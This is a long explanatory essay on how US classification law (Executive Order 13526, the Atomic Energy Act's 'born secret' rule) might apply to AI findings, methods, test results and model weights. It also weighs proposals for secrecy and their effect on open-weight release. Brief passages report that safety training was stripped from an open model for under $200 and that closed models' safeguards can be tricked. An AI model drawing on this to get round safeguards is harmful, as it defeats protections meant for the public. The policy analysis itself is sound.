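# Classifying dangerous AI capabilities for national security, and what it means for open release

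## What classification is and what open release means

Classification is a government's formal decision to keep information secret, so that only people with clearance and a need for it may have it. Governments have long classified war plans, codes and weapon designs. Whether to classify parts of artificial intelligence is a newer question, and it has become pressing because AI models can now do some of the work of an intelligence service. The clearest example is finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security responded to new models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpace humans at this work.

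Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can then download them, run the model and alter it. A government cannot keep a capability secret if a developer publishes a model that has it. People therefore dispute whether secrecy for AI amounts to a restriction on open release, whatever its supporters intend.

### What a government does when it classifies

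In the United States, presidents set the rules for classifying information by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) still treated the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) as current. That order gives the power to classify information for the first time only to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom these people have delegated the power in writing.

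Information can be classified only if four conditions are met. The official classifying it must have the power to do so. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern one of eight subjects. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

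A dangerous AI capability fits the list of subjects easily enough, since the list includes cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Ownership is harder. The order has a procedure for an agency's contractors, licensees and grantees who come up with something they believe should be secret: they protect it and send it to the agency concerned, which decides within 30 days. A company that trained a model with its own money and has no such tie to the government falls outside that procedure, and whether anyone can classify what its model finds is a legal problem of its own. (Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because a separate statute makes it secret from the moment it exists, under the name Restricted Data.)

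An official classifies information at one of three levels, based on the harm a leak could be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If in doubt, the official uses the lower level. The official also records a reason and an end date for the classification, normally within ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Each portion of a document is marked separately. If only a small part is sensitive, officials are supposed to move it to a classified annex if they can and leave the rest unclassified. A report on an AI model's abilities could well take that form.

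A person needs a clearance to read the annex. A clearance is an agency's finding that someone is eligible for access, usually made after a background check. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and must need that specific information to carry out a lawful government function. Under this last condition, called "need to know", a Navy engineer with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to see an AI model's test results unless her job requires them.

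No single American statute punishes every disclosure of classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Liability depends on what the information was, who passed it to whom, and with what intent. Some statutes apply only to government employees or people with authorised access, but many apply to everyone. The main one, the Espionage Act, mostly covers information about the national defence, whether or not an agency has marked it classified. Unlawfully gathering, keeping or passing on such information carries up to ten years in prison. One section of the Act specifically covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and publishing that also carries up to ten years. Someone who passes secrets to a foreign government's agent risks life imprisonment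 or, in certain circumstances, death. Without prosecuting, an agency can reprimand an employee or withdraw a clearance, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a person who loses a clearance may also lose their job. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is broader and makes it a crime to disclose or keep many whole classes of government information.

### Four things people mean by "classifying an AI capability"

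An official can classify a document or a fact, but not an ability itself, so people use the phrase "classifying an AI capability" to mean classifying one of four other things.

An imaginary company has trained a model to find flaws in software. The model discovers a previously unknown flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. The flaw, its location in the code and how an attacker could use it make up a *finding*. The training data, techniques and code used to build the model are the *method*. Before release, the company ran the model on a hundred test programs with planted flaws, and the model found 83 of the flaws. That score is a *test result*. The trained model itself is a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, stored on the company's servers.

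Any one of these can be secret while the other three are public. For example, the company could publish its weights, describe its method and report the score of 83, but keep the finding secret by telling only the maker of the hospital program about the flaw until a repair is ready.

Developers commonly publish a model's weights while keeping their method secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers who call a release "open" have often shared the weights but withheld the training data or the full code. They therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source", which in software traditionally means that outsiders can see everything they would need to rebuild the program. Our imaginary company could do the same, and also announce its score and the flaws it repaired.

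Companies normally keep the weights of their commercial models secret. The company writes a paper on how it trained the model, advertises the score, discloses the hospital flaw once the fix is released, and sells access to the model without giving customers the weights.

The secret test result is the least familiar of the four. A government agency could test a model and classify the score even while the model is on sale to everyone or its weights are on the internet. The June 2026 order allows for something like this. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber abilities of AI models and sets the level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The test questions, the pass mark and a given model's score are separate pieces of information, so an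 agency might release one without the others.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight parts, from computing power and data to the people who build and run it, and argue that each part can be open or closed to a different degree. They say that policymakers, with few exceptions, treat openness as a single feature of a model, which makes a ban look like the only alternative to doing nothing.

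Still, keeping one of these objects secret protects less than it seems to if the others are public. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can point the model at the hospital program and may well find the same flaw. They can also rerun the test, if its questions are public, and get roughly the same score. A rich rival can use a published method to train its own version, and rivals can learn from the score alone that the capability is possible. Publishing the weights exposes more than publishing the flaw, because people can use the weights to find many other flaws. People debating whether to keep findings or tests secret are therefore likely to end up debating the weights eventually.

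### Open, closed and gated release

Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, and the weights stay on the company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Gated access falls between the two, with the developer letting only approved users reach a model or one of its capabilities. The June 2026 order also provides for gated access. Developers and the government may together choose "trusted partners" who get early access to covered frontier models, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, Federal News Network reports. As a trusted partner, the maker of the hospital program might get to use the flaw-finding model before any attacker could.

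Nobody can recall published weights. People copy the files and pass them on, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), concluded that no one can feasibly reverse such a release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

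Released information was hard to take back even when it was on paper, and American classification rules reflect this. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that has declassified and released information may reclassify it only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An agency would have no realistic chance of meeting that condition for a popular set of model weights.

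Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain questions and answers. NTIA cites researchers who, in 2023, stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B, now an old model, for less than $200 and kept its performance intact. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

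Users can also trick closed models into answering requests they should refuse, as NTIA acknowledges. But the operator of a closed model can screen what users send, fix a failed safeguard, or cut off a customer, and can do none of this to a copy someone else holds. NTIA saw one possible remedy for open models, reducing a model's knowledge of dangerous material before its weights are published, but found little evidence on how well this holds up. Its 2024 estimates of what AI models can do are now out of date, but the two facts about weights don't depend on those estimates and matter more as models become more capable.

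A rule that ended open release would give up substantial benefits. Open weights let universities and independent auditors examine a model without asking its developer's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers instead of sending patient records to an outside company, and defenders can adapt one to their own systems. NTIA lists such benefits alongside the risks.

The choice is awkward because a developer cannot undo an open release. A developer that starts with closed or gated access can still open the model later, once the hospital program and others like it have been repaired. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose a tiered approach, in which a developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. They concede that no common standard exists for judging that evidence, so one company may publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

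### Export control, licensing and voluntary withholding

Classification limits who may know something. It is easy to confuse with other ways of keeping an AI capability from some people.

An export control is a rule requiring permission to send goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals. Whether permission is needed depends on the destination and the recipient, and the information doesn't have to be secret. If such a rule covered the method behind the flaw-finding model, two American engineers in Ohio could discuss it without security clearances, but they would need permission to send it to a colleague in another country.

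Licensing requires a developer to get permission before doing something, such as releasing a model. Once the developer has permission, the model may be available to the whole world. The June 2026 order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Lennett). Developers who join the order's voluntary framework give the government access to a model 30 days before any other organisation gets it.

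A licensing requirement can shut out open models without making anything secret. Nobel and colleagues give the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety certifications with duties that continue after release. In their view, no developer of open-weight frontier models could have met these requirements, because developers cannot update other people's copies or stop harmful uses of them. A secrecy rule may have the same effect, so it helps to ask what any proposal, whatever it is called, would require developers to do.

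Lastly, a company can choose to keep something secret. It needs no legal authority to do this, and it can change its mind. In December 2026, after consulting the US government on what to disclose, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the methods their researchers had used to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. From outside, this can look much like classification, but a rival that makes the same discovery and has made no promise to the government remains free to publish it unless a law forbids it.

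### The order of the decisions

Someone making or judging a rule about dangerous AI results faces the decisions in roughly this order, because each answer narrows the options for the next.

1. What to keep secret: a finding, a method, a test result or the weights. A proposal to "classify AI" that leaves this open is very hard to assess.
2. Which law reaches it. Classification may not cover what a private company's model produces, and export control is then the next candidate.
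3. How capable a model must be before the rule applies, who measures this, and with what test.
4. Which developers the rule binds, and whether it can treat open and closed developers equally when only the closed ones can withdraw a model.
5. Whether to withhold a particular finding, and whom to tell first.
6. How long the secrecy lasts, and who outside the deciding agency can challenge it.

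## What has been proposed for secrecy in AI

Most of the people who have called for secrecy in AI since 2024 wanted to stop foreign governments, above all China's, from stealing weights and methods from American laboratories. Some of them barely mention developers who release their weights, but their arguments also apply to open release. Publishing a model's weights gives every foreign intelligence service the file it would otherwise have had to steal, so anyone who thinks the theft would be a disaster has to explain why publication would not be.

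It helps to ask of each proposal what would be secret, from whom, who would decide, and what would become of open release.

### Guarding weights and methods from theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues for protecting both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the techniques that make training cheaper or give models new abilities. He thought stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would do China little good, and that weights would matter once a company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that the techniques needed protection immediately, because researchers were already inventing the ones AGI would depend on.

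He estimated that better techniques were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year, which compounds to roughly tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He concluded that American methods, if kept secret, could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on Nvidia's chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. On those numbers, keeping methods secret would protect a larger advantage than restricting chips.

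Aschenbrenner would restrict the key details of a given breakthrough to the people at a laboratory who need them, which he thinks is only dozens. They would hold clearances, work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The models would run in data centres with no outside connection and the physical security of a military base. He argues that only a government can vet employees that thoroughly or threaten leakers with prison. He wants the secrets treated like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, which amounts to classification, though he doesn't say which legal power the government would use.

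A later chapter, *The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project, perhaps a joint venture with the companies or a set of defence contracts. The government could classify work done under such contracts, since the problem of private laboratories owning the work would largely disappear.

These measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner responds that a 10% slowdown hurts a company that accepts it alone, but if all of a country's laboratories accept it, the country keeps 90% of its pace and still has a lead to protect.

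He rejects publishing everything because China could then use American-built superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) for free, and terrorist groups could use it to design weapons. But he expects developers to keep openly releasing models a couple of years behind the best, which would spread the benefits. He therefore envisions a delay before open release, but gives no test for when a model is old enough.

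Aschenbrenner's evidence that secrecy can work comes from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could be used in a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly withheld the result. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. The story is a good argument for withholding a finding but a weaker one for classification, because Fermi kept quiet in response to appeals from other scientists, and a more careful measurement in Heidelberg would have revealed what he withheld.

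Methods are also hard to contain, according to a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that extends its earlier work on securing model weights. A company can keep weights in one guarded place, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and what its staff know. Aschenbrenner offers quantitative trading firms as a counterexample. They keep their secrets, even though people in the business told him they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

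The value of this secrecy depends on how far ahead American laboratories are. Aschenbrenner assumed they would lead by years if they could stop the leaks. Six months later, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) called it complacent to assume that the United States was far ahead, and thought the world's best open-weight model might already be Chinese. Hiding a method gains nothing if the rival has already worked it out, and it still keeps the method from researchers at home who could have used it.

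Another critic, Kannegieter (2024), argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's framing favours national security so heavily that it neglects the option of a pause, and that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation. The second objection matters for secrecy because laboratories barred from discussing their methods with foreigners will find it harder to agree with them on safety measures.

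Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work in practice. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on their interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence operatives and laboratory researchers. They conclude that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. During an earlier investigation, which led to a March 2024 report, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

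Outsiders can't check the most striking of these claims because many of the sources are anonymous and the published text has redactions. The general worry has better support. For example, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. The laboratories may still be exposed. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's security scale, though Reuters could not verify this.

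Harris and Harris add that laboratories also keep secrets from their own government, a point Aschenbrenner mostly passes over. One former researcher told them that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. As a result, they say, China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. The secrecy they propose would therefore protect information from foreign spies without withholding it from American officials.

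Harris and Harris say a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom they regard as a security problem. A clearance requirement would probably exclude most of these researchers, and neither the project nor the laboratories could easily replace them.

They leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them as contractors or find some other arrangement. They want checks like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person controls the technology, whoever runs the project. They also want an economic "offramp" that would bring the benefits to ordinary Americans without compromising security. Paid services could do that, but publishing the project's weights would defeat security meant to stop others from getting them.

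### Making high-risk models state secrets

Arnold (2025) explicitly calls for classification in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, is an unlikely advocate because he has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed a law requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does not stop spies.

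He would sort models into three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would come under a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

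Under one proposal, a White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would decide which AI capabilities to classify. It would consider how far a model can make decisions by itself, plan strategically and resist attempts to change its goals, and whether it has both civilian and military uses.

Arnold doesn't discuss open-weight models, but his tiers would rule out releasing most of them. If the state enforces secrecy for weights from the intermediate tier upwards, developers can publish only low-risk models. Fewer models would count as low-risk than the name suggests, because his last criterion is "dual-use potential". A model that finds flaws in hospital software meets that criterion whatever its developer intends, because both the hospital and its attackers can use it.

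Classification would also burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer already keeps its weights secret. It would face vetting, audits and the threat of prosecution, but might still sell access if the rules allowed it. An open developer could no longer release models the way it does now. Arnold's argument about espionage doesn't justify this difference on its own, because better security would protect a closed company's weights whether or not they were classified. He would also need to argue that publication is too dangerous even when a developer chooses it.

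For the near term, Arnold backs the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill that asks for much less. It would have the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking and signals intelligence, write a "playbook" for highly sensitive AI systems, covering weaknesses, threat detection, security and contingency plans. As he describes it, the bill would not classify any model or stop anyone from publishing one.

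### Keeping threat assessments and tests secret

A government can also keep secret what it learns about the models without restricting the models themselves. The Hoover paper comes closest to proposing this. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to judge for themselves what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if people lost control of one. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum had set up a process for this in the United States, centered on the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department that could also do classified work with the security agencies.

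The secrets would mostly be the government's own, such as intelligence about hostile states and the most sensitive test results. Zelikow and colleagues expect that work on defences may require training a company's model further on classified data, which could put some of these secrets inside the model. Such a model would presumably need the same protection as the data. They also propose sharing the work with capable allies and having the evaluating body protect companies' trade secrets as well. Evaluators would measure the risks, and democratic government would weigh them against the benefits.

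Much of the rest would be public. The safety institutes would publish analyses and voluntary guidance, which courts could consult when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If an institute published a finding that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the developer would face liability that might bankrupt it. This liability could deter a dangerous open release without secrecy or licensing, but only if the finding is public, because an injured person would struggle to use a classified finding in court.

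The authors call for independent evaluation before release because bad actors will strip the safeguards from open weights. They also want governments to plan for a world in which nobody restricts open models.

The White House has since adopted a more secretive version of government testing, with the classified threshold in the June 2026 order. It discussed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, but defends the secrecy because the tests give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair reason to hide test results for an unreleased model, but it is less clear why developers and the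 public shouldn't know what kinds of ability the government measures.

The technology site Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that open models will fall outside the framework. If so, the secret threshold will not restrict open release, but open models, which nobody can withdraw once released, will not be tested under the framework.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises both the secrecy and this gap. The European Union can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law, whereas no outsider can see the American criteria. Some open-weight models are approaching the best closed ones in tests of cyber ability, although closed models are still better at the hardest tasks in exploiting flaws. RUSI also warns that governments cut off from American models may turn to open Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds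 on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American secrecy rule could therefore increase the use of open models that it cannot control.

Secrecy can also shut out independent testers, who RUSI expects will need more access as models become more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly called for independent evaluators to see inside developers' systems, Daily Sabah reports. Under a strict need-to-know rule, each evaluator would first need the government's approval.

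### The nuclear comparison

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would be "not misplaced" to call the most advanced models' abilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report, treats the remark as a tacit defence of the administration's recent hard line. Less than three weeks earlier, the government had used an export control to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models, and critics were calling the result de facto licensing. Ratcliffe's comparison is a political argument for letting security officials decide who gets access, but he proposed no rule, and AFP reports nothing from him about classification or open models.

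How much secrecy the nuclear analogy supports depends on which part of nuclear history is considered. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. He also notes that private nuclear power followed the government's bomb project, and he expects civilian uses of superintelligence to follow similarly.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in the materials required. Someone with the design of a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard and count, while someone with a model's weights needs only enough computers. Controlling dangerous AI therefore depends more on secrecy, and few other safeguards remain if secrecy fails. That is a strong reason to be careful before publishing a truly dangerous model, but it is no reason to treat every advanced model as a weapon, and these models have millions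 of ordinary uses. Ratcliffe was speaking at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, which was there to sell AI services to the government.

Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He says he came away believing that the government meant to confine AI to a few large companies under its control. In a January 2025 interview quoted by the website Mind Matters, he said he had asked how anyone could control the technology. He says the officials replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War," and added that they would do the same for mathematics or AI if they needed to.

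This is one party's account, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Andreessen had a stake, since he invests in AI start-ups and gave the meetings as a reason for endorsing Donald Trump. He first told the story to the journalist Bari Weiss, whose outlet, The Free Press, disclosed that he had been a small early investor in the outlet. When the story resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic had since hired the officials behind the policy, as MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reports. Sacks did not serve under Biden, so his comment is not first-hand confirmation.

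Even if Andreessen remembers the words exactly, they describe what officials might do if the need arose. The administration's October 2024 memorandum was far milder and set up government testing with some classified work. A plan to classify the mathematics of AI would also have come late, because researchers had already published much of it.

### Which proposals ask for classification

Of the written proposals, only Arnold's would create a new class of official secrets covering private companies' models.

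| Proposal | What would be secret, and from whom | Who decides | Open release | Legal classification or stronger security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | Weights and methods, from everyone except cleared staff and officials | A government-led project with the companies | Only for models a couple of years behind | Protection equal to defence secrets, with no legal route named |
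| Harris and Harris | Weights, methods and facilities, above all from China | Undecided: nationalised laboratories, contractors or another partnership | Civilian benefits, but by implication no published weights from the project | Stronger security, possibly inside a national project |
| Arnold | High-risk models and methods, from anyone without clearance; sensitive assets of intermediate-risk models | A White House task force draws the tiers | By implication, low-risk models only | Classification, under a new system |
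| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, as Arnold describes it | No new category of secrets | The NSA writes the playbook | No restriction | Stronger security |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Government data and sensitive threat assessments, from all but capable allies and partner companies | Evaluators measure risks; democratic government weighs them | Independent evaluation first | Existing classification for government work, public guidance for companies |
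| White House testing framework, as Semafor reports it | Test criteria and threshold, from the public | The White House and security agencies | Reportedly outside the framework | Classification of the test, leaving the models unclassified |
| Ratcliffe, in The Straits Times | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | No position reported | Neither: a political comparison |
| Officials' remarks as Andreessen recalls them, in Mind Matters | Areas of mathematics or AI, from researchers at large | Unnamed officials | Would end for work in those areas | Classification, if his account is accurate |

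## Finding a legal authority to classify a private AI result

Suppose the company in the hospital example finds something much worse than a flaw in a records program, and White House officials want it kept secret. The company paid for the work itself and has no government contract. A government lawyer has to find a law that covers the result. The lawyer would probably start with the executive order under which most U.S. secrets are classified, then turn to the statutes on nuclear weapons and patents, and finally consider what the government could obtain by contract.

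### Executive Order 13526

The order dates from 2009, so the lawyer should first check that it is still in force. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, announced new appeal procedures under it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The White House's order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) defines "information" to include only what the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's result therefore isn't "information" under the order, however dangerous it is.

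The order doesn't define "control", so lawyers could dispute whether an agency controls a model while testing it under the voluntary framework of June 2026. The agency controls its own copy, if it has one, and whatever its testers write down. It would be hard to argue that it also controls the company's copy, which the company can alter, sell or delete without asking. Few companies would volunteer a model for testing if that let officials classify it.

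The government can classify its own tests, such as the June order's benchmark, without stretching its legal authority. If an agency writes the questions and records the scores, the government has produced the information. Company staff who learn a secret score and repeat it in a memo must carry the classification over to the memo, which is called derivative classification. But if the company writes its own test and gets a similar score, it has used no government information and may publish the result. A company with cleared staff would therefore want careful records of where each score came from.

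The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security", even when the government owns the information. This would normally exempt a new theorem about prime numbers, but probably not one that broke a cipher used by the armed forces. The order also bars officials from classifying anything to restrain competition, which could matter if a secrecy decision favoured one AI company over another.

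National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, often comes up here because it makes classification the means of controlling fundamental research. It covers federally funded research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish, done at colleges, universities and laboratories, and sets a policy of leaving the results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency is supposed to classify the work, and it may not restrict unclassified results in other ways unless a statute provides for it. A university team that used a federal grant to invent a better training algorithm could cite the directive against an official who wanted the paper held back but wouldn't classify it. But the directive gives the lawyer no power over our company, because it limits what agencies may do to research they fund, and its definition of fundamental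 research excludes proprietary work.

Presidents write these orders alone, so a president could delete the ownership condition. But the order's sanctions, such as reprimands and loss of access, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so they would not affect a company with no such tie. The Espionage Act applies to more people, but it punishes disclosures of defence information and gives no official the power to declare a private result secret. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could classify AI research, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency action of great economic or political importance. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such a law.

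### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear secrets even if the government had no part in producing them. It does this through a broad definition. Restricted Data means "all data" on any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

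Data leaves the category only after officials decide that publishing it would pose no undue risk, under the declassification rules printed with the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*. Until then, the Act keeps it secret with no end date. Executive Order 13526, by contrast, requires an official to act before anything becomes secret.

This is why people call nuclear weapons information "born secret". In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public sources. They say the government classified his work.

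The Energy Department's regulations are cautious about classifying private work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. They must then announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, though the notice need not reveal any details.

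When deciding whether to classify new information, the department's classification director considers whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist group, whether it is already widely known, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt. The rules presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified and that basic sciences, including mathematics, physics and biology, are not. The current rules therefore don't fit the Cold War precedent that Andreessen says officials quoted to him, the classification of "entire areas of physics".

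The statute's definition suggests that a private result is classified from the moment it exists, but under the regulations the department "may classify" private information, which suggests that the result is classified only once the Secretary signs. A developer would be unwise to assume that an unsigned result is unclassified, because under the same regulations officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department has ruled on it. The regulations may also change before the statute does. A rule from the Department of Energy (2026) set them to expire five years from July 2026, unless the department extended them or withdrew the rule after public objections.

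The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass on a document, model or "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data" only if the person has a guilty state of mind. The lawmakers of the 1950s presumably meant physical models, but "information" is broad enough to cover an AI model anyway. Someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for life. A lesser offence, set out in FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, and carries up to ten years in prison.

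Zhang and Henderson discuss the possibility of injury but not advantage to a foreign nation, which may matter more for open release. A developer who posts weights on the internet knows that people in every country will download them. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had reason to believe a foreign nation would gain from the nuclear data in particular, which might not be hard to show for a country without nuclear weapons.

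Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order stopping anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation. In 1979 a judge granted such an order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in United States v. Progressive, a case that also raised free-speech questions. This power matters far more for open weights than the criminal penalties do, because even a day after release is too late for an order to help.

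The Act covers only nuclear information, so it applies to a new bomb design but not to a new biological virus. Software flaws are also outside it, with one narrow exception. Officials presume that the vulnerabilities of American nuclear weapons to sabotage are Restricted Data, so a flaw in a warhead's own controls could qualify.

### Could weights be "born secret"?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model can break the Act. If a model's answer contains instructions for a nuclear weapon, it may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model pieced the instructions together from public sources. They also argue that if an open model's weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the whole model, or perhaps just the weights responsible, may have been secret from the moment training put the information there. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the information,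 perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This leaves open developers in a worse position than closed ones, because they mostly can't filter a model's outputs.

The argument fits the statute's wording better than one might expect. Weights are information, and if a user can reliably get a secret design out of them, they seem to incorporate it. Being unreadable to the naked eye doesn't exempt a file from the Act. If it did, an encrypted blueprint would be exempt too.

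The "born secret" claim works less well for a model that hasn't stored a secret but could work one out. If training leaves a passage from a leaked document in the weights almost word for word, the data is there before anyone asks for it. A model that knows only textbook physics, and reasons its way to a design over many hours, is more like Phillips. His drawings could be Restricted Data, but not the education he needed to make them, because the Act covers data rather than the ability to produce it. Zhang and Henderson themselves say that systems able to do research on their own raise the question of when a synthesis becomes classified. As models get better at reasoning, more of the risk will come from this kind of system, for which the claim is weakest.

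Treating only some weights as secret would be difficult in practice because a model's knowledge is usually spread over a great many weights, and any one weight contributes to many unrelated answers. Finding the nuclear knowledge and removing it would be a good solution, but in 2024 NTIA found little evidence on how well such removal holds up. For now, the government would probably have to treat the whole model as secret or not classify it at all.

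Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and closed models also needs adjusting, because the definition of Restricted Data does not depend on whether the public has access to it. If a model on a public website incorporates nuclear secrets, so does an identical copy on a company's server behind a filter. But the crime is communication, and the open developer communicates the weights while the closed developer communicates only answers. Basing the distinction on communication still treats the open developer more harshly, and it fits the statute more naturally.

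Treating weights as Restricted Data also creates legal problems for the closed developer. Letting an uncleared engineer copy the weights, or renting servers from a company whose staff can read them, might count as communicating Restricted Data. The developer's filter would not help in either case, and it does not make the public service safe, since Zhang and Henderson call such safeguards "fairly porous". A court that accepted their view of weights might put most of the AI industry in possession of nuclear secrets, so I suspect that judges would look hard for a narrower reading.

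Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer had "reason to believe" its release would do harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI companies have published warnings about nuclear, chemical and biological risks from their own models, and that a court could treat these warnings as proof. That is plausible, but a general warning about future models is weak evidence about a particular one. If courts accepted it anyway, developers would have a reason to stop testing for nuclear knowledge, or at least to stop writing about it.

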